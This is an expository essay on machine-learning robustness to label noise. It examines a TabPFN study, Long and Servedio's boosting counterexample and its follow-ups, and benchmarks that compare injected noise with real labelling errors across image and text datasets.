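A reader can trust everything a simulation shows about one dataset and still doubt that the same holds for others. The April 2026 study by Hu and Ghelichi is a useful case because it gives enough detail to compare their tests with their conclusions.

### What Hu and Ghelichi tested

Hu and Ghelichi generated their tables with scikit-learn's make_classification. The two classes were equally common, and each formed a single Gaussian cluster in the two informative features. They used a version of TabPFN v2 that reads each column separately, and they switched off ensembling, which averages several predictions.

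The flat label-noise curve in the main text comes from one such table. An appendix repeats the test with three changes to the generator, one at a time: a different random seed, two clusters per class instead of one, and a class_sep of 0.5 instead of 1.

| Change to the generator | ROC-AUC, 5% of labels flipped | 20% flipped | 35% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different seed | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
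| Two clusters per class | 0.978 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| Smaller class separation | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.924 |

The largest drop is 0.011, so the main result was not a fluke of one seed. But the paper reports no averages over repeated runs and no results for other classifiers, so it cannot show whether TabPFN tolerates noise better than a random forest or a logistic regression on the same tables. It also doesn't state whether any test labels were flipped, though the high scores rule this out.

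Another test in the appendix shows how much the results depend on the particular dataset generated. Hu and Ghelichi kept class_sep at 0.5, injected no label noise and increased the number of rows from 3,000 to 12,000. ROC-AUC varied between 0.873 and 0.995, with the lowest score at 10,500 rows. That range of 0.122 is about eleven times the largest drop in the label-noise tests. More data should not hurt a classifier, so the likely cause is the generator. It draws the random weights that tilt and stretch each cluster after it has drawn the points, so changing the number of rows also changes the shape of the clusters, even with the same seed.

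### Attention as evidence of a mechanism

One experiment can justify a general conclusion if it reveals a mechanism that would work the same way on other data. Hu and Ghelichi looked for such a mechanism in the attention weights of TabPFN, a transformer. This type of neural network repeatedly updates its internal description of each column using information from the others. The attention weights determine how much each column contributes to an update, and their average over the rows shows how heavily the model uses each column.

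The simplest of their measures is the attention ratio, the average weight on an informative column divided by the average weight on any other column. They also ranked the columns by attention and measured how concentrated the attention was:

KL₁ = Σ pᵢ × ln(d × pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of attention that column i receives and d is the number of columns. KL₁ is 0 if every column receives the same share. With 16 columns, it is about 2.1 if two of them split all the attention equally. KL₂ measures the distance from an ideal pattern with equal weight on the informative columns and almost none elsewhere, so a low value is good.

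As the share of flipped labels rose to 35%, KL₁ stayed above 1, KL₂ stayed fairly low and the informative columns still ranked highest. In the appendix test with smaller class separation, the attention ratio in the last layer fell from 110 at 5% noise to 57 at 35%. At a ratio of 57, the two informative columns still received about 89% of the attention given to features.

This is good evidence that TabPFN still found the right columns. It is weaker evidence of robustness, because a classifier can use the right columns and still draw the wrong boundary. Linear discriminant analysis did that when one class was rare and 30% of the labels were wrong.

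Attention can also change a lot without affecting performance. In a test without injected label noise, Hu and Ghelichi added columns computed from the informative ones, for example by squaring them. With the different seed, the attention ratio fell from 81 to 6 as the number of these columns rose from 2 to 128, while ROC-AUC stayed at 0.997. The new columns carried much of the same information, so the model could use either set. Hu and Ghelichi acknowledge that this makes attention harder to interpret.

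They also call their explanation of the robustness speculative. TabPFN may have learned during pretraining to look for columns that consistently predict the label, but they could not separate the effect of the pretraining data from that of the network's design. They suggest that pretraining comparable models on different kinds of synthetic data and comparing their behavior would be more decisive. Until someone does this, the attention results support conclusions only about the tables that produced them.

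### From a few tables to a general claim

The abstract describes irrelevant columns, correlated columns and label noise as common problems in fields such as finance and healthcare, and calls TabPFN "highly robust under these sub-optimal conditions", though it does say that the tests used synthetic data. The label-noise results support only the narrower claim that, with 6,000 rows from a balanced table that has two informative features, this version of TabPFN ranks new examples almost as well when 35% of the training labels are flipped uniformly as when very few are.

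The details in that statement matter. Whether linear discriminant analysis withstood uniform noise depended on class balance, and in simulations by Zhang and colleagues, TabPFN itself performed poorly at 40% noise when the training set was small. Hu and Ghelichi used four times as many rows in their label-noise test as in their baseline, and they did not repeat the test with fewer.

When a model does badly on a real table, the cause may be the number of columns, redundant columns, too few rows or wrong labels. Changing one factor at a time is useful because it shows which of them hurts performance, but it cannot detect harm from a combination. TabPFN coped with 512 columns when no labels were flipped, and with 35% flipped labels when there were 16 columns. Neither result shows how it would do with 512 columns, 1,500 rows and 35% flipped labels. This combination could be much harder than either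 problem alone, because random columns give a classifier more chances to find patterns that fit the wrong labels by accident.

Hu and Ghelichi report that they could not test tables with both many rows and many columns, where they think the model might perform poorly, because extracting the full attention weights takes a lot of memory. They also write that someone still needs to check whether the same attention patterns appear on real data.

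### Synthetic tests of a model trained on synthetic tables

A random forest is trained from scratch on each new dataset, whereas TabPFN has already been pretrained on synthetic tables. TabPFN may therefore do well on another synthetic table only because it resembles the tables used in pretraining.

TabPFN's developers split each pretraining table in two and trained the model to predict the labels in one part from the examples in the other. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model trained in this way approximates Bayesian prediction:

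p(y | x, D) = ∫ π(y | x) p(π | D) dπ

D is the training data for the new problem, and π is a process that could have generated it. The formula averages the predictions of all such processes and weights each by its probability given the data. That probability depends on how well the process fits the data and on how common it was in pretraining.

Suppose the tables used to pretrain TabPFN often had a few useful columns, many useless ones and some randomness in the labels. On a new table with the same structure, TabPFN would then give a lot of weight to simple patterns in a few columns and treat scattered exceptions as random. This is well suited to a make_classification table with two informative features and flipped labels. Hu and Ghelichi give a similar explanation, that pretraining was meant to expose TabPFN to uninformative columns and outliers. If they are right, their test shows that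 pretraining worked on the kind of data it was designed for.

Outsiders cannot measure this overlap, but it is not always a problem. If real tables also resemble the pretraining tables, good performance will carry over to them. TabPFN's strong results on real benchmarks are consistent with this, but Zhang and colleagues note that those results are evidence only about the kinds of dataset in the benchmarks.

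Their own regression experiments show that TabPFN can fall behind a standard method when the data is less familiar. They generated tables with 100 features and 500 rows, let between 1 and 30 features affect the outcome, and estimated the size of each effect from TabPFN's predictions. With low random variation and 5 relevant features, the mean squared error for those effects was 0.0016, compared with 0.0015 for SCAD, a standard method for problems where few features matter. With 30 relevant features, TabPFN's error was 0.022 and SCAD's was 0.011.

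In the extreme case, a regression in which all 100 features mattered equally, more data did not help TabPFN, so a lack of data cannot explain the failure. Zhang and colleagues suspect that linear relationships with so many relevant features were rare in pretraining.

This result shows that tests with few relevant features can miss a serious weakness. Both studies of TabPFN under label noise used such tests, with at most two informative features. The result comes from a regression problem with no wrong labels, so it does not show that label noise would harm TabPFN when many features matter. An easy way to start testing this would be to raise the number of informative features in make_classification to 100.

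### Why one failure counts for more than one success

The claim that TabPFN is robust to uniform label noise covers a large class of datasets, so success on one of them cannot establish it. A clear failure on one would refute the claim if it is meant to hold without exception. If a classifier passes on one dataset picked at random from some population, that result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with failure on as many as 95% of the datasets in that population. It takes about 60 successes in a row to bring that figure down to 5%. Even then, the conclusion covers only the population sampled, so 60 successes on tables with two informative features are not evidence about tables with 100.

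A famous result about boosting shows how much we can learn from a single failure. Boosting combines many simple rules into a weighted vote. For each example, the votes add up to a score, and the sign of the score decides the class. The margin is the score multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), so it is positive if the vote is right and large if the vote is also decisive. Many boosting algorithms choose the weights that minimise the total of a penalty φ(z), where z is the margin. AdaBoost, the best known, uses φ(z) = e⁻ᶻ.

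By the 2000s, researchers knew that AdaBoost often did badly on noisy data. The usual explanation was that its penalty grows exponentially as an example moves further to the wrong side of the decision boundary, so the algorithm gives too much weight to mislabeled examples. Researchers had also proposed milder penalties, such as LogitBoost's φ(z) = ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), in some cases explicitly to fix this problem. It was reasonable to hope that one of them would make boosting robust.

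Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that no convex potential booster tolerates random label noise on every dataset. Their theorem covers every penalty that is smooth and convex, never increases with the margin, still slopes downward at a margin of zero and approaches zero for large margins. Because it is convex, such a penalty grows at least in proportion to how decisive a wrong vote is. For every such penalty and every uniform noise rate between 0 and 50%, there is a dataset that a weighted vote can classify perfectly, but on which the vote that minimizes the penalty under noise gets half the examples wrong.

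### How four examples defeat boosting

The dataset consists of four examples with two features each, and the two features also serve as the simple rules. All four examples are positive:

- The "large-margin" example is at (1, 0).
- The "puller" is at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small positive number.
- Two identical "penalisers" are at (γ, −γ).

The first feature is positive for all four, so a vote that uses only this feature makes no mistakes. The second feature is misleading for the penalisers.

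Noise causes trouble, for example, when LogitBoost's penalty is used with γ = 0.02 and 10% of the labels are flipped. One in ten copies of the large-margin example then has a negative label, and the penalty for that copy grows with the weight on the first feature. This limits the best weight to about 2.5 if the vote uses only that feature. At that weight, the other three examples score about 0.05, so their penalties are almost as high as if the vote were undecided.

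The algorithm can reduce the total penalty by giving some weight to the second feature. This doesn't affect the large-margin example, where the second feature is zero. It raises the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each penaliser's, so at first the gain outweighs the loss. The total penalty is lowest with a weight of about 2.5 on the first feature and 9.3 on the second. The average penalty is then 0.561, compared with 0.587 for the best vote that uses only the first feature. But these weights give each penaliser a score of 0.02 × (2.5 − 9.3), or about −0.14, which puts both in the wrong class and makes half the algorithm's answers wrong.

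The outcome depends on γ. If γ is 0.1 instead of 0.02, the best weights are about 4.0 and 1.6, and the vote classifies all four examples correctly despite the noise. For this penalty and noise rate, the outcome switches when γ is about 0.057. A researcher who tested only the dataset with γ at 0.1 would have seen a perfect result at 10% noise and could easily have concluded that the method was robust. Because γ has to suit the penalty and the noise rate, the theorem does not provide one dataset that defeats every penalty at every noise rate.

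Long and Servedio also ruled out two common remedies, stopping the algorithm early and capping the total size of the weights. To defeat early stopping, they rotated the dataset so that the bad solution lay along a single feature, which the algorithm reached in its first round. For any cap fixed in advance, they constructed another dataset on which the algorithm gets almost half the examples wrong. They doubted that a cap that adapts to the data would work, but left the question open.

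Their experiment used a larger dataset, with 4,000 examples across both classes and 21 features that could each be +1 or −1. In 1,000 examples, all the features matched the label. In another 1,000, the first 11 matched and the last 10 did not. In the remaining 2,000, called penalisers, 5 random features from the first 11 matched, as did 6 from the last 10. At least 11 features matched in every example, so a majority vote of all 21 was always right. But a vote of the first 11 alone got every penaliser wrong.

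With 10% of the labels flipped, the majority vote has a training error of about 10%, all of it from the flips. Across 100 such datasets, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, which has a milder penalty. Every feature is informative. On average, each of the first 11 matches the label in 73% of examples and each of the last 10 in 55%. The algorithms failed because they weighted the features badly. A check on whether they used informative features, like the attention measures for TabPFN, would not have detected this failure.

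### Later answers to Long and Servedio

One response was to use a non-convex penalty, which can level off for examples far on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so the algorithm can in effect ignore them. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) examined LogitBoost on the 21-feature problem and found that mislabelled large-margin examples and pullers had relatively large weights in training, while each penaliser had a small one. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) reports that RobustBoost, a non-convex algorithm, was very insensitive to label noise on a variant of the problem. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) found experimental support for BrownBoost, another non-convex algorithm, and proposed a way to tune its settings automatically.

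A second response kept convexity but let the penalty fall below zero. In 2015 van Rooyen and colleagues proposed the "unhinged" penalty, φ(z) = 1 − z. If a share η of the labels is flipped, the expected penalty for an example with margin z is

(1 − η)(1 − z) + η(1 + z) = 1 − (1 − 2η)z

Noise only makes the line less steep, so for any fixed limit on the size of the weights, the best vote is the same with and without noise.

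Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, found a tiny dataset on which the unhinged penalty gives the wrong answer for half the data even when every label is correct. The penalty rewards a bigger margin on an example that is already right as much as progress on one that is wrong. In their dataset, two examples with large feature values outweigh a third that makes up half the data. Adding noise does not make the result worse, so the method satisfies a formal definition of robustness while doing no better than chance. Others have found that it gives reasonable accuracy on natural data, and a failure on a constructed dataset does not show how often a method fails in practice.

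The third response, *What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022), questioned what the original counterexample had refuted. It kept the convex penalties and the general boosting procedure, but used them to build decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers instead of weighted votes over the whole dataset. On Long and Servedio's four examples, these classifiers reached the best possible prediction, whereas the weighted votes failed whenever γ was below some threshold.

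A tree has an advantage because it can adjust its prediction separately in each region of the data. Uniform noise below 50% brings the recorded labels in a region closer to an even split but does not change the majority class, so the tree's prediction stays the same. A weighted vote must use the same weights everywhere, so it may misclassify some examples to reduce the penalty on others.

The four-example dataset is a very easy test for a tree. Every example is positive, so a tree that always predicts positive is perfect. Mansour and colleagues also assume that the training data covers every possible example, which rules out overfitting. With a limited sample, a deep tree can put a mislabelled example in its own region and learn the wrong label.

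Still, Mansour and colleagues corrected a common misreading of Long and Servedio's theorem. Long and Servedio had stated that it applied to weighted votes, and had pointed to other boosting algorithms that provably tolerate uniform noise. According to Mansour and colleagues, almost all the papers that cited the theorem reduced it to the claim that noise defeats convex boosting, usually without mentioning the type of classifier. Long and Servedio had used a single dataset to refute a general claim, and many readers drew from it an opposite claim that was also too general.

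The theorem doesn't apply to TabPFN, which is not a boosting algorithm. But the 21-feature problem is easy to generate, has many informative features and is known to defeat some respected methods. Neither Hu and Ghelichi nor Zhang and colleagues tried it. If TabPFN did well on it at 10% noise, that would be more impressive than another flat curve on two Gaussian clusters.

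## The case that real labelling errors differ from injected ones

Uniform flips are as likely to hit an obvious case as a doubtful one, so testing a classifier on more generated datasets would not satisfy everyone. Errors made by people, web searches and labelling software are rarely spread so evenly. Online sellers list all-season tyres under summer tyres, an image search for ladybugs returns flies, and software that reads medical reports can misread the same phrase every time. Such errors affect particular examples and follow patterns that a classifier can learn.

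Suppose an online shop offers 9,000 summer tyres and 1,000 all-season tyres, and its sellers list 600 of the all-season tyres as summer tyres but make no other mistakes. Only 6% of all the labels are wrong, but 60% of the all-season tyres are mislabelled, so a classifier that correctly learns the most common label for each kind of tyre will call every all-season tyre a summer tyre. More data from the same sellers won't help. If an experimenter flips 6% of the labels at random instead, the right label is still the most common one for both kinds of tyre.

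A method that handles random flips well may therefore fail in practice. Several groups have tested this on datasets with real errors, with mixed results.

### Ten noise-robust methods on medical images

Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, compared standard training with ten noise-robust methods on seven datasets. Their benchmark, LNMBench, covers uniform noise, simulated instance-dependent noise and real errors. The methods belong to four families:

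- T-Revision and VolMinNet estimate the transition matrix and correct for it.
- SCE and CDR change the training procedure so that the network fits wrong labels less readily.
- Co-teaching, Co-teaching+, CoDis and JoCoR train mainly on examples that the network already fits well, on the assumption that wrong labels are harder to fit.
- DISC and DivideMix also set suspicious examples apart, but then use them with labels that the network itself predicts.

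Ma and colleagues injected noise into four datasets and used three others that already had real labelling errors. DRTiD has 3,100 retinal photographs, which community health workers graded for diabetic eye disease and experts graded again. Kaggle DR+ is a much larger collection of retinal photographs. CheXpert has 224,316 chest X-rays. Software extracted its training labels from radiology reports, and eight radiologists provided its test labels. Ma and colleagues give no noise rate for any of these three datasets.

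The table shows the accuracy (%) of standard training and six of the methods, averaged over the last five passes through the training data. The images show bowel tissue, and the injected label noise is simulated and instance-dependent.

| Method | Tissue images, 50% injected noise | DRTiD, real errors | Kaggle DR+, real errors | CheXpert, real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 56.5 | 46.4 | 65.6 | 37.1 |
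| SCE | 56.2 | 56.0 | 65.9 | 40.5 |
| CDR | 59.1 | 50.8 | 67.9 | 38.0 |
| Co-teaching | 86.5 | 38.3 | 62.4 | 35.3 |
| CoDis | 86.1 | 41.8 | 52.1 | 34.3 |
| DISC | 82.1 | 45.2 | 54.0 | 31.4 |
| DivideMix | 82.4 | 41.1 | 54.0 | 21.2 |

The four methods that gained 25 to 30 points under injected noise did worse than standard training on all three real datasets. SCE and CDR, which had gained little under injected noise, did better.

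In practice, a developer would choose when to stop training by keeping the version of the network that scores best on a validation set, whose labels are also noisy. Ma and colleagues also report results for that version. On DRTiD, standard training scores 59.4%, more than 4 points above the best of the ten other methods. On CheXpert, however, six of the ten beat standard training. The advantage of SCE and CDR therefore depends partly on which version of the network is scored.

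It is also unclear how much of the failure is due to the errors being real, because the real datasets have some very rare classes, while the tissue images have nearly balanced ones. Rare classes can make these methods do worse than standard training even when the errors are injected. When Ma and colleagues injected 20% noise into a skin-lesion dataset with rare classes, Co-teaching reached 73.1% and DivideMix 66.7%, against 80.0% for standard training. Early in training, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two classes, because they were as hard for the network to fit as wrongly labelled ones.

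Ma and colleagues' attempt to fix DISC suggests the same conclusion. They gave it a separate selection threshold for each class and made two other changes, and its accuracy on DRTiD rose from 45.2% to 57.2%. The modified method was the most accurate on all three real datasets by the measure in the table. Because they made the three changes together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the thresholds.

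### Random flips and human errors in the same images

A cleaner comparison keeps the images and the noise rate fixed. In *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one that tested TabPFN) ran standard training and nine noise-robust methods on CIFAR-100, a standard dataset of 50,000 small training images in 100 classes. In one condition, about 40% of the labels were random. In the other, the labels came from CIFAR-100N, a version of the dataset labelled by paid crowd workers, also with about 40% errors. All the networks had the same basic design and had been pretrained on other data.

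| Method | Accuracy (%), 40% uniform noise | Accuracy (%), 40% human errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.4 | 56.8 | 2.6 |
| SCE | 69.3 | 61.4 | 7.9 |
| ELR | 78.2 | 69.2 | 9.0 |
| TURN | 78.6 | 69.5 | 9.1 |
| Co-learning | 81.7 | 71.2 | 10.5 |
| DISC | 82.2 | 73.3 | 8.9 |
| DeFT | 82.9 | 65.5 | 17.4 |
| DivideMix | 83.1 | 72.9 | 10.2 |
| UNICON | 83.2 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| IDO | 83.8 | 73.6 | 10.2 |

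Human errors hurt standard training only slightly more than random ones do, but they hurt noise-robust methods much more. Zhang and colleagues' noise-robust method, IDO, improved on standard training by 24.4 points under uniform noise but by only 16.8 points under human errors. Even with a larger pretrained network, IDO reached 92.4% under uniform noise but only 81.4% under human errors.

Unlike the medical results, these clearly show that noise-robust methods can help a great deal with real errors. They also show that a test with uniform noise would have overstated the final accuracy of most of the methods by about 10 points. That is a large error for a developer who needs to know how well a system will work, even if they chose the right method.

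### How much damage real errors do

The first controlled comparison had suggested that real errors were milder than injected ones. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020) searched Google for images of the classes in two datasets, Mini-ImageNet (100 everyday classes) and Stanford Cars (196 car models). Three to five workers checked each of 212,588 images against its label, making about 800,000 judgements in total. The researchers then replaced some of the original training images with wrongly labelled ones from the search, at ten rates from 0% to 80%. For comparison, they flipped labels uniformly at random at the same rates.

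For networks trained from scratch, standard training averaged 64.9% accuracy over the ten noise rates on Mini-ImageNet with web errors, and 58.3% with uniform noise. The gap was much wider on Stanford Cars, at 77.7% against 53.8%. With a pretrained network, uniform noise was still worse on Stanford Cars, but the two kinds of noise did about equal damage on Mini-ImageNet. The Mini-ImageNet result is hard to interpret because the pretrained network had already learned from ImageNet, the source of Mini-ImageNet's classes. All the accuracies are the highest reached at any point in training, measured on clean labels, and a developer with only noisy labels could not identify that point.

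Text gave the opposite result. Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues (2024), in *AlleNoise*, collected 502,310 product titles in 5,692 categories from Allegro, a Polish online marketplace. About 15% of the products were in the wrong category. The researchers knew this from customer complaints and from corrections by the company's own experts, which also supplied the right category. They trained the same language model on the correct labels, on the real errors and on four kinds of injected noise, each at 15%:

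| Training labels | Accuracy of standard training (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74.9 | – |
| Uniform noise | 72.0 | 2.9 |
| Each category flipped to the next one in the list | 71.9 | 2.9 |
| Flips between neighbours in the category tree | 71.8 | 3.1 |
| Flips between categories that the model tends to confuse | 70.8 | 4.1 |
| Real errors | 63.7 | 11.1 |

The real errors did almost four times as much damage as uniform noise at the same rate.

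These two results disagree partly because the errors are of different kinds. Jiang and colleagues kept the labels and replaced images with wrong ones from outside the list of classes. Some images labelled as ladybugs showed flies, for example, but Mini-ImageNet has no class for flies, so no test image of a fly could expose the mistake. Every original image that remained in the training set kept its correct label. Uniform flips are worse because they give a good image of one class the label of another. The errors at Allegro also do this, and consistently. If safety shoes are listed as ankle boots, the model learns to put safety shoes in the wrong category, and the test can expose this mistake because it includes safety shoes.

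Jiang and colleagues suggested another reason, that mislabelled images from the web resemble correctly labelled ones. A network trained on a picture of a fly labelled "ladybug" still learns something about small insects. Both explanations could be true, and their experiment does not distinguish between them.

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *NoisywikiHow*, used a similar replacement for text. Their dataset has 89,143 short instructions from the how-to website wikiHow, and a classifier must predict which of 158 goals each instruction serves. Nobody made the errors while labelling, although the paper's title refers to "real-world noisy labels". The researchers replaced instructions with the most similar ones from other categories, starting with the closest matches. BART, the best of seven language models on clean labels, fell from 61.7% to 60.3% with 10% noise and to 49.8% with 60% noise.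 These results are therefore better evidence about one way of imitating human labelling errors than about real ones.

### Confused classes and confused examples

Real labelling errors can depend on both the class and the individual example, but a transition matrix captures only the dependence on class. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) separated the two kinds of dependence.

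Researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Three workers labelled each image in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, such as cats, trucks and ships. The researchers used these labels to build several noisy sets. Majority voting gave 9% wrong labels, and taking one worker's label per image gave about 18%. The "worst" set, which uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, has 40% wrong labels. For CIFAR-100, one worker labelled each image, and 40% of the labels were wrong.

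For every set, Wei and colleagues calculated the transition matrix of the human errors and used it to inject errors. The injected noise had the same rate and the same confusions between classes as the human errors, but affected random examples within each class. Any difference in accuracy between the two kinds of noise comes from which examples the workers mislabelled.

In the worst set for CIFAR-10, standard training reached 92.9% accuracy with clean labels, 86.7% with injected errors and 77.7% with human errors. The gap between injected and human errors was much smaller in CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 56.7% with injected errors and 55.5% with human ones.

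Wei and colleagues also found statistical evidence that real labelling errors depend on the image as well as its class. They sorted the images of each class into five groups of similar images and tested whether the pattern of errors varied between the groups more than expected by chance. It did for nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 but only about half of those in CIFAR-100.

In the 2025 comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that DivideMix did about 10 points worse on CIFAR-100 with human errors than with uniform noise. When Wei and colleagues injected noise that matched the human confusions between classes, the same method did only 0.7 points worse with human errors than with the injected noise. The two groups used different networks and training schedules, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that most of the gap on CIFAR-100 comes from workers confusing similar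 classes, such as snakes and worms. An experimenter can inject that kind of noise with an ordinary transition matrix, without deciding which individual examples are difficult.

### Damage and repair

Jiang and colleagues summed up web errors as less harmful than uniform noise but harder for current methods to tackle. This sounds contradictory until one separates two quantities:

damage = accuracy of standard training on clean labels − its accuracy on noisy labels

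share repaired = (accuracy of the noise-robust method on noisy labels − accuracy of standard training on noisy labels) / damage

Label noise that lowers accuracy only slightly can still be hard to correct for, even though a good method can almost undo some much larger losses. The next table gives the accuracy of standard training (in percent) and the gain (in percentage points) from the best noise-robust method among those tested under both kinds of noise.

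| Dataset and noise rate | Injected noise | Standard training, injected | Standard training, real | Best gain, injected | Best gain, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, average of 0–80% (Jiang and colleagues) | Uniform | 58.3 | 64.9 | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Stanford Cars, average of 0–80% (Jiang and colleagues) | Uniform | 53.8 | 77.7 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100N, 40% (Zhang and colleagues) | Uniform | 59.4 | 56.8 | 24.4 | 16.8 |
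| CIFAR-100N, 40% (Wei and colleagues) | Same transition matrix | 56.7 | 55.5 | 15.1 | 15.6 |
| CIFAR-10N worst set, 40% (Wei and colleagues) | Same transition matrix | 86.7 | 77.7 | 6.9 | 14.9 |
| AlleNoise, 15% (Rączkowska and colleagues) | Uniform | 72.0 | 63.7 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Only the web errors did less damage than the injected noise. This partly explains the smaller gains in those two rows, since a method cannot recover accuracy that was never lost. On Stanford Cars, standard training with clean labels reaches about 91% or 92%. Relative to that baseline, MentorMix, Jiang and colleagues' method, recovered roughly 37% of the accuracy lost to uniform noise and 40% to 45% of that lost to web errors. By this measure, the damage from web errors was no harder to repair. Dropout, an old and general technique against overfitting, did slightly better than MentorMix on web errors.

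The Mini-ImageNet results support the original claim. MentorMix would have repaired equal shares of the damage from web errors and injected errors only if accuracy on clean labels were about 66%, barely above the average of 64.9% for web error rates up to 80%. Accuracy on clean labels must have been higher than that, so MentorMix repaired a smaller share of the damage from web errors.

AlleNoise is the clearest case of label errors whose damage is hard to undo. The best method recovered 45% of the accuracy lost to uniform noise and almost none of the much larger loss from real errors. CIFAR-10N is the opposite case. Its human errors reduced accuracy more than twice as much as the matched injected ones, but DivideMix brought accuracy back to 92.6%, close to the 92.9% of standard training on clean labels. Some of that gain comes from DivideMix being a better training method even on clean labels,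 where it reaches 95.4%. Compared with that figure, its accuracy was only 2.8 points lower with human errors and 1.8 points lower with injected ones.

So real errors are not always milder than injected ones, and they are not always harder to repair.

### Why some errors are hard to repair

Most of the methods in these studies rely on the fact that a neural network usually learns the broad pattern of a class before it memorises exceptions. Early in training it therefore fits correct labels well and wrong labels badly, so a method can drop or relabel the examples that fit badly. This works if the wrong labels are conspicuous. Rączkowska and colleagues contrast an electric toothbrush labelled as a winter tyre, which random flipping can produce, with a ceiling dome that a seller had listed as a pendant lamp. The first mistake is obvious, but spotting the second takes some knowledge of lamps.

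A common explanation is that real errors lie near the boundary between two classes, where examples of both look alike. If so, they would do little damage and be hard to repair. Suppose 55% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. A classifier that calls them all healthy is wrong about 55% of them, while one that calls them all ill is wrong about 45%, so the mistake lowers accuracy by 10 points. If 95% of the patients had the disease, the same mistake would lower it by 90. Errors that change the classifier's decision only in doubtful cases therefore do little damage. They are also hard to find, because where both labels are common, neither looks out of place.

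The sellers' errors don't quite fit this account. An expert has no doubt that an all-season tyre is not a summer tyre, so the damage is large, but the errors are hard to find because so many sellers make the same mistake. Rączkowska and colleagues found that AlleNoise has many categories in which over half of the labels are wrong, typically specialised ones whose products sellers put in a more general or more familiar category.

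The damage an error does thus depends on how certain the true class is, and whether a method can repair it depends on whether the wrong label stands out from the labels of similar examples. This may be why the errors in CIFAR-10N were so easy to repair. Even in its worst set, workers mislabelled trucks as cars, or cars as trucks, only about 25% to 30% of the time, so the correct label was still the most common one.

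Several observations support the idea that networks learn real errors as if they were patterns:

- Rączkowska and colleagues checked how often the model repeated sellers' mistakes on products that it had not seen in training. By the end of training it did so for up to 70% of the mislabelled products. With uniform noise the figure was close to zero, and with flips between similar categories it was 2% to 8%.
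- Wei and colleagues found that networks memorised images with human errors more readily than images with injected ones, at the same noise rate.
- Jiang and colleagues found that under uniform noise, accuracy peaked early and then fell sharply as the network memorised the flips. With web errors the fall was much smaller, and on Stanford Cars it was close to zero. Stopping the training early, a simple remedy for random flips, therefore gains little.

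None of the three groups measured how far the mislabelled examples lay from a class boundary. The observations show that real errors are easier to learn than random ones, but closeness to a boundary is only one possible reason.

Methods that discard examples can reduce accuracy. Rączkowska and colleagues implemented self-paced learning so that it drops the 15% of examples in each batch that the model fits worst. This raised accuracy by 0.6 points under uniform noise but lowered it by 4.6 points, to 59.1%, with the real errors. The researchers suspect that the method discarded correct examples from small categories, much as Co-teaching did with rare skin lesions.

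### Whether the ranking of methods carries over

A developer may not mind that injected noise misjudges the damage if it still picks the right method. The rank correlation measures this. It is 1 if two tests put the methods in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The published accuracies, including those of standard training, give the following values:

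| Injected noise | Real errors | Methods | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, same transition matrix | CIFAR-100N | 18 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-100N | 10 | 0.82 |
| AlleNoise titles, flips between categories the model confuses | AlleNoise | 10 | 0.65 |
| AlleNoise titles, uniform | AlleNoise | 10 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, same transition matrix | CIFAR-10N, worst set | 18 | 0.00 |

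On CIFAR-100, methods rank similarly under injected noise and human errors. The main exception under uniform noise is DeFT, which fell from fourth place to eighth with human errors. Without it, the correlation would be 0.95. This drop seems to depend on the network. With a larger one, DeFT came second of five methods under both kinds of noise, although its score for human errors comes from the paper that introduced the method.

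The zero for CIFAR-10 is less serious than it looks, because DivideMix came first and ELR+ second under both kinds of noise. A developer who wanted only the best method would have chosen correctly. But with injected errors, 14 of the 18 methods scored between 85.3% and 87.4%, and only DivideMix beat standard training by more than a point, so a reader would conclude that most noise-robust methods are not worth using. With human errors, standard training came second to last, and methods that had looked useless were well ahead of it. Co-teaching, for example, went from 1 point below standard training to 6 points above.

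The five best methods on AlleNoise scored within 0.1 points of each other, so there was hardly any ranking among them to predict. The failures matter more than the order at the top. Self-paced learning came third under uniform noise but last with real errors. It also came last when labels were flipped between categories that the model tends to confuse, so this harder kind of injected noise would have revealed the weakness. Uniform noise is the least informative choice here, which is a good reason to inject other kinds as well.

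In LNMBench, the ranking of methods on tissue images with 50% injected noise has a weak negative correlation with their rankings on the three datasets with real noise, ranging from about −0.4 to −0.1. The datasets also differ in their images and class balance, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the noise alone.

### What datasets with real errors leave open

Defenders of synthetic tests reply that a dataset with real errors is only one sample of one error pattern. In the medical benchmark, SCE was the best of the ten published methods on DRTiD and CheXpert, but in the image comparison it was the weakest noise-robust method on CIFAR-100N. DivideMix was the best of the 18 methods in the image comparison on both crowd-worker datasets, but it scored 16 points below standard training on CheXpert. Choosing a method by its success on one real-noise dataset could therefore be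 as misleading as relying on random flips.

The same task can produce very different errors depending on how people do the labelling. For CIFAR-10N, workers had two minutes to label ten images and got bonuses for volume, and about 18% of the individual labels were wrong. An earlier project, CIFAR-10H, collected human labels for the CIFAR-10 test images with no time limit and removed participants who did badly on easy images. Wei and colleagues report that about 5% of its labels were wrong, and argue that such checks distort the natural pattern of errors. But many companies also check their labellers, so it is hard to say which dataset is more realistic.

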